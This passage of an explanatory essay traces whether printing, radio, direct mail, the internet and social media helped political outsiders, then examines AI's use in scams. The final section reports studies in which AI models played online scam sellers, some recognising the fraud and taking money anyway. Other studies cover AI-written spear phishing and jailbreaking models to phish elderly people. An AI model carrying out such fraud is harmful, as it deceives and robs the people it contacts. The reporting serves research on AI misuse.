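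Another concern is that the estimate for 1530 goes from no clear effect to 52 points when the method changes. Rubin argues that the Church's own demand had drawn presses to the towns least inclined to convert, which hid the presses' effect. This is plausible, but yet another method gave no significant effect for 1600. The published version of the paper, Rubin (2014), puts the effect by 1600 at 29 points or more. Presses probably did help the Reformation, but the exact figures are not very reliable. The pattern may also be partly specific to Germany. *The reformation and the book*, a reassessment of the historical evidence, questions whether it holds for the rest of Europe.

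### Why competition between printers mattered

A town could have a press and still print nothing by Luther. Dittmar and Seabold (2019) found in *New media and competition* that the amount of competition between a city's printers predicted what they published. About 40% of cities with any printing had only one firm.

City councils mostly opposed the reformers at first, and they gave printers official work. A city's only printer risked losing that work by publishing Luther, because the council could invite a rival to set up. In a city with several firms, usually only one had the council's contract. The others had less to lose, and they needed something different to sell. All five of Strasbourg's major firms, including one run by a committed Catholic, printed Protestant works.

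Competition also made books cheaper. Dittmar and Seabold report in an LSE Business Review article that prices in a city fell by 25% when another printer opened there.

*New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2017), an early draft of the same research, gives figures for 191 German-speaking cities. Cities with two or more printers just before the Reformation went on to produce about 265 more Protestant publications by 1554 than otherwise similar cities in the same region with one printer. They produced hardly any more Catholic ones.

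Cities with several printers might simply have had more readers who liked new ideas. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of printers between 1508 and 1517 to isolate the effect of competition. A master printer's death tended to break up local cartels and let newcomers in, and its timing had nothing to do with Luther. They estimate that each additional printer led to about 134 more Protestant publications and about 56 more Catholic ones. So competition may have increased religious argument on both sides, with the Protestants gaining more.

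What printers published also seems to have affected politics. Cities that printed more Protestant material between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass laws establishing the Reformation. A one-standard-deviation increase in this material was associated with a 6 to 9 percentage point higher chance of such a law. This is only a correlation, but it also appeared among neighbouring cities, which would have had similar rulers and customs.

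### How rulers responded to print

Rulers left printing almost unregulated for its first decades. As Protestantism spread, some cities restricted religious printing, and other governments introduced licensing. In England, for example, a royal charter of 1557 confined most printing to members of a London guild, the Stationers' Company. The Spanish Habsburgs, who ruled the Low Countries, burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555.

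Printers were harder to control where they competed. An LSE project that mapped 114,483 books and pamphlets found that competition did even more to spread new ideas in cities with little political autonomy.

The Church and its allies also used the press. Printers in Erfurt and Strasbourg who sold Luther's works also published the Pope's condemnation of him. Luther had written in German to reach people who didn't know Latin. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in everyday language rose sharply after 1517 in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones. Some of what was printed in Catholic cities was probably Protestant, but Catholic writers seem to have copied Luther's use of everyday language.

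None of this restored the Church's monopoly, but much of the control over religion that the press had helped take from Rome went to kings and princes. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each German ruler decide the religion of his territory, with exceptions for some cities, and in England the crown took over the church.

### German radio under two governments

Governments had more control over radio than over printing. In Germany, the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924, and from 1926 a regulation banned political content. The government dropped this policy in 1929, when the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against war reparations. After that, stations broadcast news and speeches that favoured the government, and the Nazis and Communists got almost no airtime.

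*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares voting in districts with better and worse radio reception in the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933. It estimates that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of the 18.2% they received.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the stations. He had never been allowed on the radio before, and he spoke on it 16 times in the next five weeks.

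| Campaign | Nazi appearances on radio | Appearances by the government of the day | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1932 | 3 | 16 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 0 | 17 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 28 | 40, including the Nazis' 28 | 43.9% |

By March 1933, radio was helping the Nazis. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would have won 41.0% of the vote that month without radio, so radio accounted for about a quarter of the party's gain since November 1932.

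This is good evidence that the broadcasts caused the changes. Districts with good reception moved against the Nazis and then towards them as the content changed, whereas they should have kept leaning the same way if the only difference was that they were richer or more urban. Good reception also made no difference before the stations carried political news. The estimate for March 1933 is less certain, because the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. If this intimidation was worse in places with good reception, it would explain some of the effect.

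The dates don't support propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's claim later that year that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The party rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, during an economic depression, while its opponents ran the stations. It gained control of radio because President Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor. The previous government had made the takeover easier by placing the regional broadcasters under the Interior Ministry in the second half of 1932.

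Even without rivals on the air, the Nazis couldn't persuade everyone. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Semitic broadcasts led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, identified partly by massacres of Jews during the Black Death. The broadcasts led to fewer denunciations where the population had not been anti-Semitic in the past.

### Father Coughlin's rented network

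Radio in the United States was more open to outsiders, at least to those who could pay for airtime. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926 and turned to politics in the Depression, blaming bankers and communists for people's troubles. The CBS network picked up his programme in 1930 but dropped it a year later because he refused to tone it down. Coughlin then bought time from individual stations and built his own network.

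By the mid-1930s Coughlin had 30 million weekly listeners, according to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021). They sent him more than 10,000 letters a day, often with a small donation. He supported President Roosevelt in 1933, but in 1936 he called Roosevelt a liar and helped found a party to run against him.

Wang used differences in terrain to measure Coughlin's influence. Suppose two counties are the same distance from one of Coughlin's transmitters, but a ridge blocks part of the signal to one of them. Residents there will find it harder to hear him, for a reason that shouldn't otherwise affect how they vote. Wang used engineering software to calculate the signal each county received and the signal it would have received on flat ground. This let Wang compare counties with the same flat-ground signal but different actual signals.

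Wang's (2020) dissertation, *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, contains an earlier version of the study. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with many Catholics.

Several checks make this result convincing. Exposure to Coughlin's stations didn't predict how counties had voted in earlier elections, and exposure to network stations that didn't carry him had no such effect. Also, 25 of his 33 stations were already in his network in 1933, when he still supported Roosevelt, so he hadn't chosen most of them for an anti-Roosevelt campaign.

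In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang puts Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 11% for Fox News. This means that, among listeners who could still be persuaded, Coughlin turned more than a quarter against Roosevelt. Coughlin's rate is uncertain because nobody has county-level figures for his audience. The best national figure comes from a 1938 poll that asked people whether they had listened to him before the 1936 election.

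Coughlin was much better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning votes for his own party's candidate, who got about 2% of the vote. Roosevelt won by a landslide.

But Coughlin's influence lasted after he left the air. In 1940 and 1944, one standard deviation more exposure to his broadcasts still lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 3 points. More exposed cities were also more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation. His influence may have lasted because people had heard him every Sunday for years.

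Coughlin was vulnerable because he rented his airtime. In late 1939, after he became openly anti-Semitic, the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code that barred controversial subjects from sponsored programmes. Many people believed the code was aimed at him. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he was off the air in 1940. The government stepped in only after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when it banned his newspaper from the post. In 1942 his Church superiors told him to give up politics or the priesthood, and he went back to his parish.

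### Conservative broadcasters and the Kennedy administration

About twenty years later, conservative preachers and activists had built much larger networks. By 1964, Carl McIntire's programme was on more than 400 stations and had an estimated 20 million listeners, the historian Paul Matzko writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Clarence Manion and Billy James Hargis were each on more than a hundred stations. All three opposed communism and the Kennedy administration.

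Engist, Matzko and Merkus (2024), in *Conservative Talk Radio and political persuasion in the US, 1950–1970*, used old station lists to find when each county first got a conservative talk radio programme. Republican candidates for the House of Representatives gained almost two percentage points on average in counties with the programmes, compared with counties without them, according to ICPSR's *Rediscovering how mid-century conservative talk radio influenced American politics* (2024). Matzko gives a rise of 3% within two elections, part of which later faded.

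This is weaker causal evidence than Wang's, because stations chose to carry the programmes. A station owner may have bought McIntire's show because the area was already turning conservative. Engist and colleagues found no clear Republican gains before the programmes arrived, which makes this less likely. But an owner could have noticed a change in local opinion before it affected an election.

The Kennedy administration responded with regulation designed to break up the broadcasters' business. Its main tool was the Fairness Doctrine, a federal policy requiring stations to air contrasting views on controversial issues. A station that sold McIntire half an hour might have to give his critics free time to reply, so carrying him became a financial risk. Matzko calls this a "massive government censorship campaign" and blames it for the broadcasters' decline later in the decade. Supporters of the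 doctrine would say it gave listeners the other side. Either way, the government had much more power over these broadcasters than it would have had over a pamphleteer, because stations needed a federal licence.

Black Southerners gained from radio in the same period. In another chapter of the dissertation, Wang used the terrain method to study stations with programmes for Black listeners. Areas with better reception had more registered Black voters in the early 1960s and more local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and their representatives in Congress gave more support to civil rights bills. This is the clearest case of levelling in the history of radio. Organisation probably played a large part, since new voters and local chapters can keep exerting influence after a programme ends.

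### Talk radio after the Fairness Doctrine

After the federal government repealed the Fairness Doctrine in 1987, stations no longer had to balance one host with another. By 1990, nearly 300 of them carried Rush Limbaugh, the most successful of the new conservative hosts. Pienkny (2025) finds that the growth of conservative talk radio raised the Republican vote in presidential, Senate and House elections from the early 1990s, and that the effect lasted for decades.

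Pienkny also finds that talk radio increased deaths from alcohol, overdoses and suicide. Talk radio could conceivably have contributed to these deaths, but the places where it grew might instead have been in decline for other reasons. In that case, the estimated effect on voting would be less reliable too.

By then, conservative hosts were well established. In the opinion article *Talk Radio Is Turning Millions of Americans Into Conservatives*, Matzko (2020) counted conservative or libertarian hosts on 12 of the 15 most popular talk shows and a left-leaning host on only one. According to a review in The New Republic, right-wing broadcasters brought millions of voters into the Republican Party and pushed the party further right. Kennedy's officials had tried to contain this movement, but it now had regular access to the party.

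### Cheap copies and cheap writing

Book prices fell after Gutenberg by nearly as much as the 90% fall in production costs in the hypothetical budget, but what became cheaper was copying a text, not writing it. Luther still had to write every pamphlet himself, but printing made it cheap to reach each additional reader. Radio made it cheap to reach additional listeners, since an hour on a station cost Coughlin the same whether a thousand people listened or a million.

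Copying digital text was already almost free before chatbots existed, so AI mainly makes writing and conversation cheaper. The success of Luther and Coughlin is good evidence that outsiders gain from cheaper distribution, but much weaker evidence that they gain from cheaper writing and conversation.

Starting to print also always cost more than starting to use AI. In the mid-1500s, a full set of printing equipment cost as much as a skilled worker earned in four to ten years, so reformers depended on printers who expected to make a profit. A fringe group using a chatbot doesn't have to convince anyone that its pamphlet will sell.

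Radio had few channels, so outsiders were easy to remove. One industry code was enough to silence Coughlin, who had relied on 33 stations in 1936. A similar code could not take AI writing tools away from everyone, because people can run open models on their own computers. In this respect AI is more like printing, which rulers struggled to suppress when a printer in the next city could reprint whatever they had banned.

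But having few channels also helped the outsiders who got onto them. In the early years of radio, Coughlin had little competition from other political speakers, and listeners couldn't choose from thousands of programmes. Someone who posts AI-written articles today competes with everyone else who has the same tools, and would find it very hard to match Coughlin's persuasion rate.

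## Who gained from direct mail, the internet and social media

Radio could carry only a few speakers like Father Coughlin, but many people can use direct mail, websites and social media at once. The same is true of AI, so these media are a better guide than radio to what happens when newcomers and established groups get the same cheap tool.

### Richard Viguerie's mailing lists

In the early 1960s, American conservatives who disliked the Republican Party's leaders had few ways to raise money. Parties, trade unions and a handful of very rich donors controlled access to campaign funds, according to *The World of Richard Viguerie at 90*, an article on Viguerie's own website, ConservativeHQ. Richard Viguerie had been learning how companies sell by post, and in January 1965, two months after the conservative Barry Goldwater lost the presidential election, he founded a company to raise political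 money the same way.

Direct-mail fundraising depends on a list of people who have given before. Suppose a group sends 100,000 letters to strangers at 30 cents each, and 1% reply with $20. The group spends $30,000 and gets back $20,000, but it now has the addresses of 1,000 donors. If it writes to them every month for a year, and 10% send $20 each time, it spends another $3,600 and raises $24,000. Overall, the group has made $10,400 and still has the list. In The Hill's *Building a movement vs. trashing your opponent* (2014), Viguerie recalls that established political professionals regularly criticised him when a mailing didn't make an immediate profit.

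Direct mail suited conservatives because there were not yet many of them. The historian Takahito Moriyama describes their rise in *Empire of Direct Mail* (2022). In an article on the same subject, Moriyama calls conservatism a peripheral force in mid-century America and notes that advertisers valued direct mail because they could choose who received it. A television advertisement for a cause with 3% support is mostly wasted, but a letter can be sent only to people likely to agree.

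By 1977, conservative consultants held computerised lists of about ten million names, according to *The Formation of the New Right*, a chapter of Moriyama's book. America's main trade union federation published two reports on them that year. According to one, a 1974 law had helped Viguerie by limiting how much each person could give to a campaign, which made a long list of small donors more valuable.

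Political direct mail changed few minds, and its senders didn't expect it to. A Democratic strategist quoted in Post45's *Organized Discontent* (2022) said that direct mail was for "the already committed". It mainly helped political groups organise, by finding scattered supporters and raising money from them. It also changed how these groups were organised. The American Conservative Union, for example, relied on mailings for money and support instead of building local chapters, so its supporters had less reason to meet each other.

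Liberals soon copied the method. Roger Craver, who helped create the campaign group Common Cause around 1970, became a pioneer of direct mail on the left. But conservatives kept an advantage for many years. In NonProfit PRO's *Political Direct Marketing 2004* (2004), Viguerie said that the left had "certainly caught up" and that the Republican lead in fundraising by mail had basically gone.

By then the outsiders had become part of the establishment. The introduction to C-SPAN's interview with Viguerie, *America's Right Turn* (2004), credits him with helping to build the movement that elected President Reagan in 1980. How much his letters contributed is hard to check because the post reached every county, so researchers can't compare places with and without it the way Wang did for Coughlin's broadcasts. Still, a lead of several decades in raising money probably helped a good deal.

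### Equalisation and normalisation

In the 1990s, political scientists asked whether the web would help small parties compete with large ones. The equalisation hypothesis was that it would, because anyone could publish a website and the web gave large parties no special advantage. The normalisation hypothesis was that large parties would come to dominate online as they did elsewhere.

Margolis and Resnick (1999) argued for the normalisation thesis in *Party Competition on the Internet in the United States and Britain*. They wrote that small American parties went online first, but that the big ones had mostly taken over by 1996. In July 1998, the web directory Yahoo listed 632 American party websites, of which 410 (65%) belonged to Democrats or Republicans. Of the 119 British party sites it listed, 75 (63%) belonged to the three largest national parties.

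Links from other websites were more evenly spread. The Democratic and Republican national committees each had more than 3,000, and the Libertarian Party had nearly 80% as many. Its candidate had won only about 0.5% of the presidential vote in 1996. The Libertarians also kept their large website as up to date as their rivals did, but they had less money to advertise it or pay search engines for prominent placement, and they got less attention from general political sources.

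So the Libertarians had come close to equality in production while still winning very few votes. Margolis and Resnick had expected something like this. Under their version of normalisation, small parties can be more visible online than in newspapers, as long as this doesn't win them elections. Their claim is therefore hard to refute by counting websites, and they called their own evidence "hardly conclusive".

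Rachel Gibson and Stephen Ward found in 1996 that British minor parties competed on a more equal footing online, but most later research contradicted this. Gibson and McAllister (2014), in *Normalising or Equalising*, describe a run of studies in which larger parties had better websites, with more information and more ways to take part or donate. Koc-Michalska and colleagues conclude that the evidence "largely disproved" equalisation between large and small parties. However, these studies mainly compared what was on the websites, which doesn't show how many people visited them.

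### Who read political websites

The political scientist Matthew Hindman used records of web visits from ten million American households in *Voice, Equality, and the Internet* (2007), an early draft of his book *The Myth of Digital Democracy*. Political websites received 0.12% of visits, compared with 2.9% for news sites and 10.5% for pornography.

Hindman also compared the audiences of news websites with the circulation of printed newspapers:

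| Rank of outlet | Share of newspaper circulation | Share of visits to news websites |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19% | 29% |
| 11–100 | 42% | 27% |
| 101–500 | 30% | 23% |
| Below 500 | 9% | 21% |

The biggest and smallest outlets both had a larger share of the audience online than in print. Hindman calls the gap between them the "missing middle". The smallest outlets' combined gain did not give each one a larger share, because it was divided among many more of them. About 6,500 small websites shared 21% of the online audience, while about 560 small newspapers shared 9% of print circulation. The average small website therefore had about 0.003% of the online audience, a fifth of the average small newspaper's share of circulation. Each of the top ten websites had about 900 times the average small website's share.

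Part of this difference is because newspapers used to have local monopolies. The *New York Times* couldn't easily sell papers in a small town in Washington State, but people there could read its website. Hindman therefore also compared the print and online audiences of the 200 largest newspapers, which published mostly the same articles in both forms. The top ten had 30% of the circulation and 42% of the web traffic. More than two-thirds of the papers had a smaller share online than in print.

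Search engines contributed to this concentration because they ranked a page partly by how many other sites linked to it. A new site therefore needed links to get visitors, but it also needed visitors to get links. Hindman called the result "Googlearchy". *The True Face of Digital Democracy* (Waisman, 2009), a review of Hindman's book, reports that a site could lose most of its traffic if it slipped from first to fourth in Google's results.

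News is also expensive to produce. At Knight Ridder, then a large newspaper company, printing and distribution made up only about a third of operating costs, so a newcomer with free distribution would still have had to pay the rest. AI could lower some of those remaining costs, which might seem to give small outlets a better chance this time.

Opinion blogs let anyone publish at almost no cost, but readers still gathered around a few writers, many of whom had belonged to an elite profession before they started blogging. About eight million Americans had started a blog of some kind by late 2004. In a sample of 5,000 widely read blogs, the top ten got 48% of the visits. Lawyers, academics and professional journalists wrote most of the leading political blogs.

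Slee (2010), in *The Myth of Digital Democracy, by Matthew Hindman*, collects the replies of Hindman's critics. Some said no serious person had promised a revolution, but Slee quotes people who had. A more reasonable objection was that the internet only had to give a wider range of people more chances to take part.

The internet sometimes let an unknown person change what the country was talking about. In September 2004, during the presidential election campaign, CBS News broadcast a report based on documents about President Bush's military service. That night an anonymous member of a conservative web forum wrote that no typewriter of the early 1970s could have produced them. Two large conservative blogs took up the claim, newspapers followed, and CBS admitted that it couldn't verify the documents. But the claim depended on blogs and newspapers that already had an audience to spread it.

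Another critic complained that Hindman's data were old, but more recent figures don't suggest that audiences have since spread out. MediaPost's *10 Publishers Account For Half Of All Online News* (2016) reports that ten publishers had 47% of American online news traffic in 2015. These publishers together owned about 60 sites, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Hindman's 29% for ten sites.

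### Politicians who joined Twitter

Social media offered newcomers an existing audience. In *Social Media and Political Contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim (2020) studied 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 and ran for Congress. They compared small donations just before and after each politician joined, in states with high and low Twitter use.

Candidates may join Twitter just as they start to campaign harder, but harder campaigning should raise donations in both kinds of state. A bigger jump where Twitter was popular therefore suggests that Twitter itself raised donations. Petrova and colleagues also found no sudden increase in advertising or news coverage that could explain the difference.

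For politicians who had never been elected to Congress, joining Twitter raised donations over a whole campaign by 1 to 3.1% more in states where Twitter was popular than where it was less popular. The effect was negligible for experienced politicians. The extra money came from people who hadn't given to the candidate before, which suggests that Twitter helped voters discover candidates they didn't know. Voters already knew members of Congress, who therefore had less to gain.

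The levelling effect is small. A newcomer who expected to raise $100,000 in small donations would get between $1,000 and $3,100 more. The full benefit of Twitter could be larger, since the study measures only the difference between states. Petrova and colleagues put the persuasion rate at about 1%, similar to that of political mailings. They measured donations rather than votes.

The newcomers' advantage may not have lasted. In *The Returns to Viral Media*, Böken, Draca and colleagues (2025) studied 501 members of Congress from January 2019 to October 2020, when nearly every politician had an account. A member's posts got almost 3,000 likes a day on average, but the median was 31. On days in the top 10% for likes, members who received any small donations got about 5.3% more. On days below the top 20%, likes had no clear effect on donations.

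A few members therefore received most of the benefit. Böken and colleagues estimate that the five members who got the most attention on Twitter raised 10 to 25% more over the election cycle than those outside the top 50. Members also competed for the same readers. If two of them shared a fifth of their followers and one had a very popular day, the other was about one percentage point less likely to have one, from a baseline of about 10%.

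Böken and colleagues conclude that Twitter helped newcomers while it was new, and later helped only people who could regularly attract a lot of attention. The two studies don't quite prove this, because the later one includes only sitting members of Congress. Twitter may also have continued to widen the competition in another way, since the politicians who did well there were often not those who did well on television or in the *New York Times*.

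### Mobile internet and populist parties

Challengers to governments gained more clearly from mobile internet. 3G networks made it practical to browse the web on a phone. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G coverage from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as access grew.

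Mobile internet lowered approval of the government only where the government didn't censor the internet, and the fall was larger where it censored newspapers and television. People seem to have been learning things online that other media had kept from them. After the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, people in areas with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that mobile internet raised approval instead.

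*Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2021) covers 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018. It reports that governing parties lost votes as 3G spread. The votes went mainly to populist opposition parties on both left and right, which claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Other opposition parties didn't gain.

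In a 2019 column, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya link the rise of populism to the lower cost of reaching voters. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because moderate opposition parties could use the same networks just as cheaply. Populists probably gained because their message fitted what people were reading about their governments, so voters were ready to believe it.

Some of these populist parties were fringe movements, while others were already large and well funded before 3G arrived. Their advantage may also have been temporary, because once a populist party wins office, voters can use their phones to read about its scandals.

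### Twitter and Donald Trump

In *The Effect of Social Media on Elections*, Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz (2024) estimate that a 10% increase in the number of Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's share of the vote by 0.2 percentage points in both the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Many people had believed that Twitter helped him win in 2016.

Counties with many Twitter users tend to be younger and more urban, so simply comparing them with other counties would be misleading. Fujiwara and colleagues instead used South by Southwest, a Texas festival where Twitter advertised itself in March 2007. Some counties happened to have more people who joined Twitter and followed the festival's account that month. Their friends then joined too, and those counties still had more users years later. The researchers compared them with counties where similar numbers of people had followed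 the festival's account before then. The number of these March joiners in a county didn't predict how it voted before Twitter existed, going back as far as 1924, but it did predict a lower vote for Trump.

Most of the change came from independents and moderates who voted for the Democrat. Twitter had little effect on elections to Congress, even in the same years, so it didn't turn people against Republicans in general. Moderates may have disliked Trump's own tweets. Users may also have seen a lot of criticism of him, since tweets about him were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. The persuasion rates, 8.6% in 2016 and 9.4% in 2020, are far higher than Petrova and colleagues' 1% for donations, perhaps because Twitter users saw tweets about Trump for months.

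These results don't show that Trump would have done better without Twitter. Television and newspapers reported his tweets everywhere, including to people without accounts, and a comparison of counties can't detect an effect that reached all of them. Rotesi found that Twitter lowered the Democratic vote between 2008 and 2016, measuring Twitter's spread by following basketball players with accounts as they moved between teams. Fujiwara and colleagues point out that Rotesi combined three elections, which makes it impossible to check whether the places studied were already voting differently before Twitter.

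Even so, the study suggests that the candidate who gets the most attention on a new medium does not necessarily gain the most from it. Trump got more attention on Twitter than either of his opponents, but he did slightly worse in places where more people used Twitter.

### Who kept control of the audience

Websites and social media accounts were cheap because other companies ran the search engines and platforms that brought people to them. In the mid-2000s, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft handled 95% of searches, according to Hindman, and more than a quarter of visits to political websites came directly from a search engine. A small party no longer needed a newspaper editor to mention it, but it needed to rank well in search results, which those three companies controlled.

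Social media companies can also take a politician's audience away. Twitter suspended Trump's account after his supporters invaded the Capitol in January 2021. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, reversed the suspension and changed which posts were most visible. Fujiwara and colleagues note that many observers thought these changes made what users saw more conservative. If they were right, Musk's purchase changed what millions of people read about politics, and the politicians who used Twitter had no say in it.

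Elites also have limited protection against platform bans, but they have more alternatives. A president banned from one platform still has reporters, rallies and rich supporters. After he was banned, Trump started his own platform, and he won the presidency again in 2024. A fringe group that loses its only popular account may have no other way to reach its followers.

The companies' own positions are not completely secure. In 2007, MySpace was the most visited website in Hindman's data, excluding pornography sites, with 6.3% of visits compared with Google's 4.8%. Within a few years most of its users had left for Facebook, and control over what they saw passed from one company to another.

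Conservatives kept their gains from direct mail for longer than newcomers seem to have kept theirs from Twitter, possibly because a group could own its mailing list. It could then change printers, raise money from the same people for decades and send them whatever it liked. A politician with a million followers on Twitter can't take them to another platform, and the company decides how many of them see each post.

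## What AI has done for scam artists

Scam artists should gain more than almost anyone from cheap persuasion, because they can profit by persuading a tiny fraction of the people they contact. A scammer who contacts a million strangers and takes $1,000 from 50 of them has made $50,000, while a political party needs millions of votes on the same day. Scammers also learn quickly which messages work, since they can count the money. They don't have to keep an audience the way a politician on Twitter does, and they can use a new name tomorrow, so backlash hardly matters to them. Scott Alexander predicted that most persuasive bots would be selling scams.

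### The cost of people who never pay

A scammer has to spend time on many people who will never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed that as potential victims become rarer, the fraction of them that a scammer can profitably pursue falls dramatically. This is why scammers say they are from Nigeria. The absurd story puts sceptical people off at the first email, so the scammer spends time only on those who might pay.

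AI makes conversations with targets much cheaper for scammers. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had AI models act out a common scam in which a seller offers a free item online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. Each conversation cost about 1.5 cents, including the AI that played the buyer. Suppose the fee is $35 and a human scammer, who could earn $5.47 an hour elsewhere (roughly the average Russian wage in 2023), spends ten minutes on each conversation.

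| | Human scammer | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per conversation | 91 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Success rate needed to break even | 1 in 38 | 1 in 2,333 |
| Result of 1,000 conversations with one victim | $877 loss | $20 profit |

The calculation leaves out the cost of finding people to talk to. If that adds 10 cents per conversation, the AI needs one victim in about 300 conversations to break even, and a success rate of one in 1,000 loses $80 for every 1,000 conversations. The cost of finding people therefore limits scammers as well as campaigns, although a scammer can accept a much lower success rate.

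In Squire's experiment, the buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. The buyers were AI models that knew they were in a simulation, so this doesn't show how many people would pay. The experiment is better evidence of what commercial and open models will agree to do. Eight of the ten models played the seller in nearly every conversation, and in 133 conversations a model recognised the scam and took the money anyway. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but usually changed the terms so that the buyer paid nothing until delivery.

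### Phishing emails

Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to click on a link or give away information. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent such emails to 101 people, recruited mainly through universities, and recorded who clicked (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024).

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
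| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI and checked by a person | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the AI may really have been somewhat better or worse than the experts. The difference in cost is clearer. The AI looked each person up online and wrote an individual email for about 4 cents, while the researchers needed 34 minutes per person to do the same by hand. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), which used the older GPT-4, had already argued that AI would move scammers from mass emails to personal ones, because personal emails now cost so little more than mass ones.

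Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profit, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a figure from legitimate online marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. At a 54% click rate, an AI email earns about $1.72 on average. It costs 14 cents, including a minute of the scammer's time at Russian wages. The experts' email earns about the same but takes half an hour, so it loses about a dollar. They estimated that building the AI system costs $16,120, which a scammer would recover after about 10,200 emails.

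These profits depend on a click rate that may be far higher than most people's. The participants in that study had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, and a message about research is likely to interest someone at a university. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers, which works out to 4.5 clicks per 100 emails. At that rate per email, each one would earn about 14 cents, so an email that cost 14 cents to produce would only break even. The emails in this test were less personal and would have cost less. Nobody sent the volunteers human-written emails for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether AI was better than a person at deceiving them.

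Personal details seem to help scammers more than they help political persuaders. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), an analysis of 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages, the most personalised messages were rated 7.6 points more convincing than the least personalised, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people were less suspicious of AI-written emails than of real phishing emails, and least suspicious of the more personal ones. Personalisation added very little in the political experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. This is probably because an email about someone's own work appears to come from a person who knows them, which makes up for the sender's lack of credibility, whereas mentioning the reader's age doesn't make a political argument much stronger.

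### Romance scams

In a romance scam, the scammer spends weeks becoming someone's friend or partner and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked on such scams in Southeast Asia. Many were survivors of human trafficking who had been forced to do the work. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and won their trust by text message, while the other 13% ran the business and took the money.

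All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish and translate messages and draft replies. No interviewee described AI running a whole scam, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper. This is consistent with Squire's figure of 1.5 cents, which comes from conversations of only a few messages, while a romance scam lasts for weeks.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could win people's trust. For seven days, 22 people texted with two partners without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. Several praised it for being attentive, which suggests that AI can persuade people by responding attentively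 as well as by supplying information.

The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The staff recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. Agreeing to install a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over one's savings.

### AI's share of fraud losses

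Losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of those losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Posing as a company's executives or suppliers | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
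| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Posing as government officials | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares almost certainly understate how often scammers use AI. Most victims can't tell whether a chatbot translated a message, and the FBI says that many don't realise how far AI may be involved. Gressel and colleagues' interviews suggest that AI use is routine in the compounds that run many of the investment scams.

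But the $893 million may also include losses that would have happened without AI. A victim who paid after reading an AI-polished message might have paid after reading the original. Some complaints may also mention AI for other reasons, such as the scammer selling a fake AI trading program. The amount that AI added to losses could be well above or below the FBI's figure.

The trend in reported losses doesn't show whether AI has increased them. Losses rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the next three years. In dollars, however, the annual increase grew from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2025. Cryptocurrency and the pandemic probably contributed to the earlier growth, and nobody knows how fast losses would have risen later without AI. The FBI began recording mentions of AI only in 2025, so its count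 can't show a trend yet.
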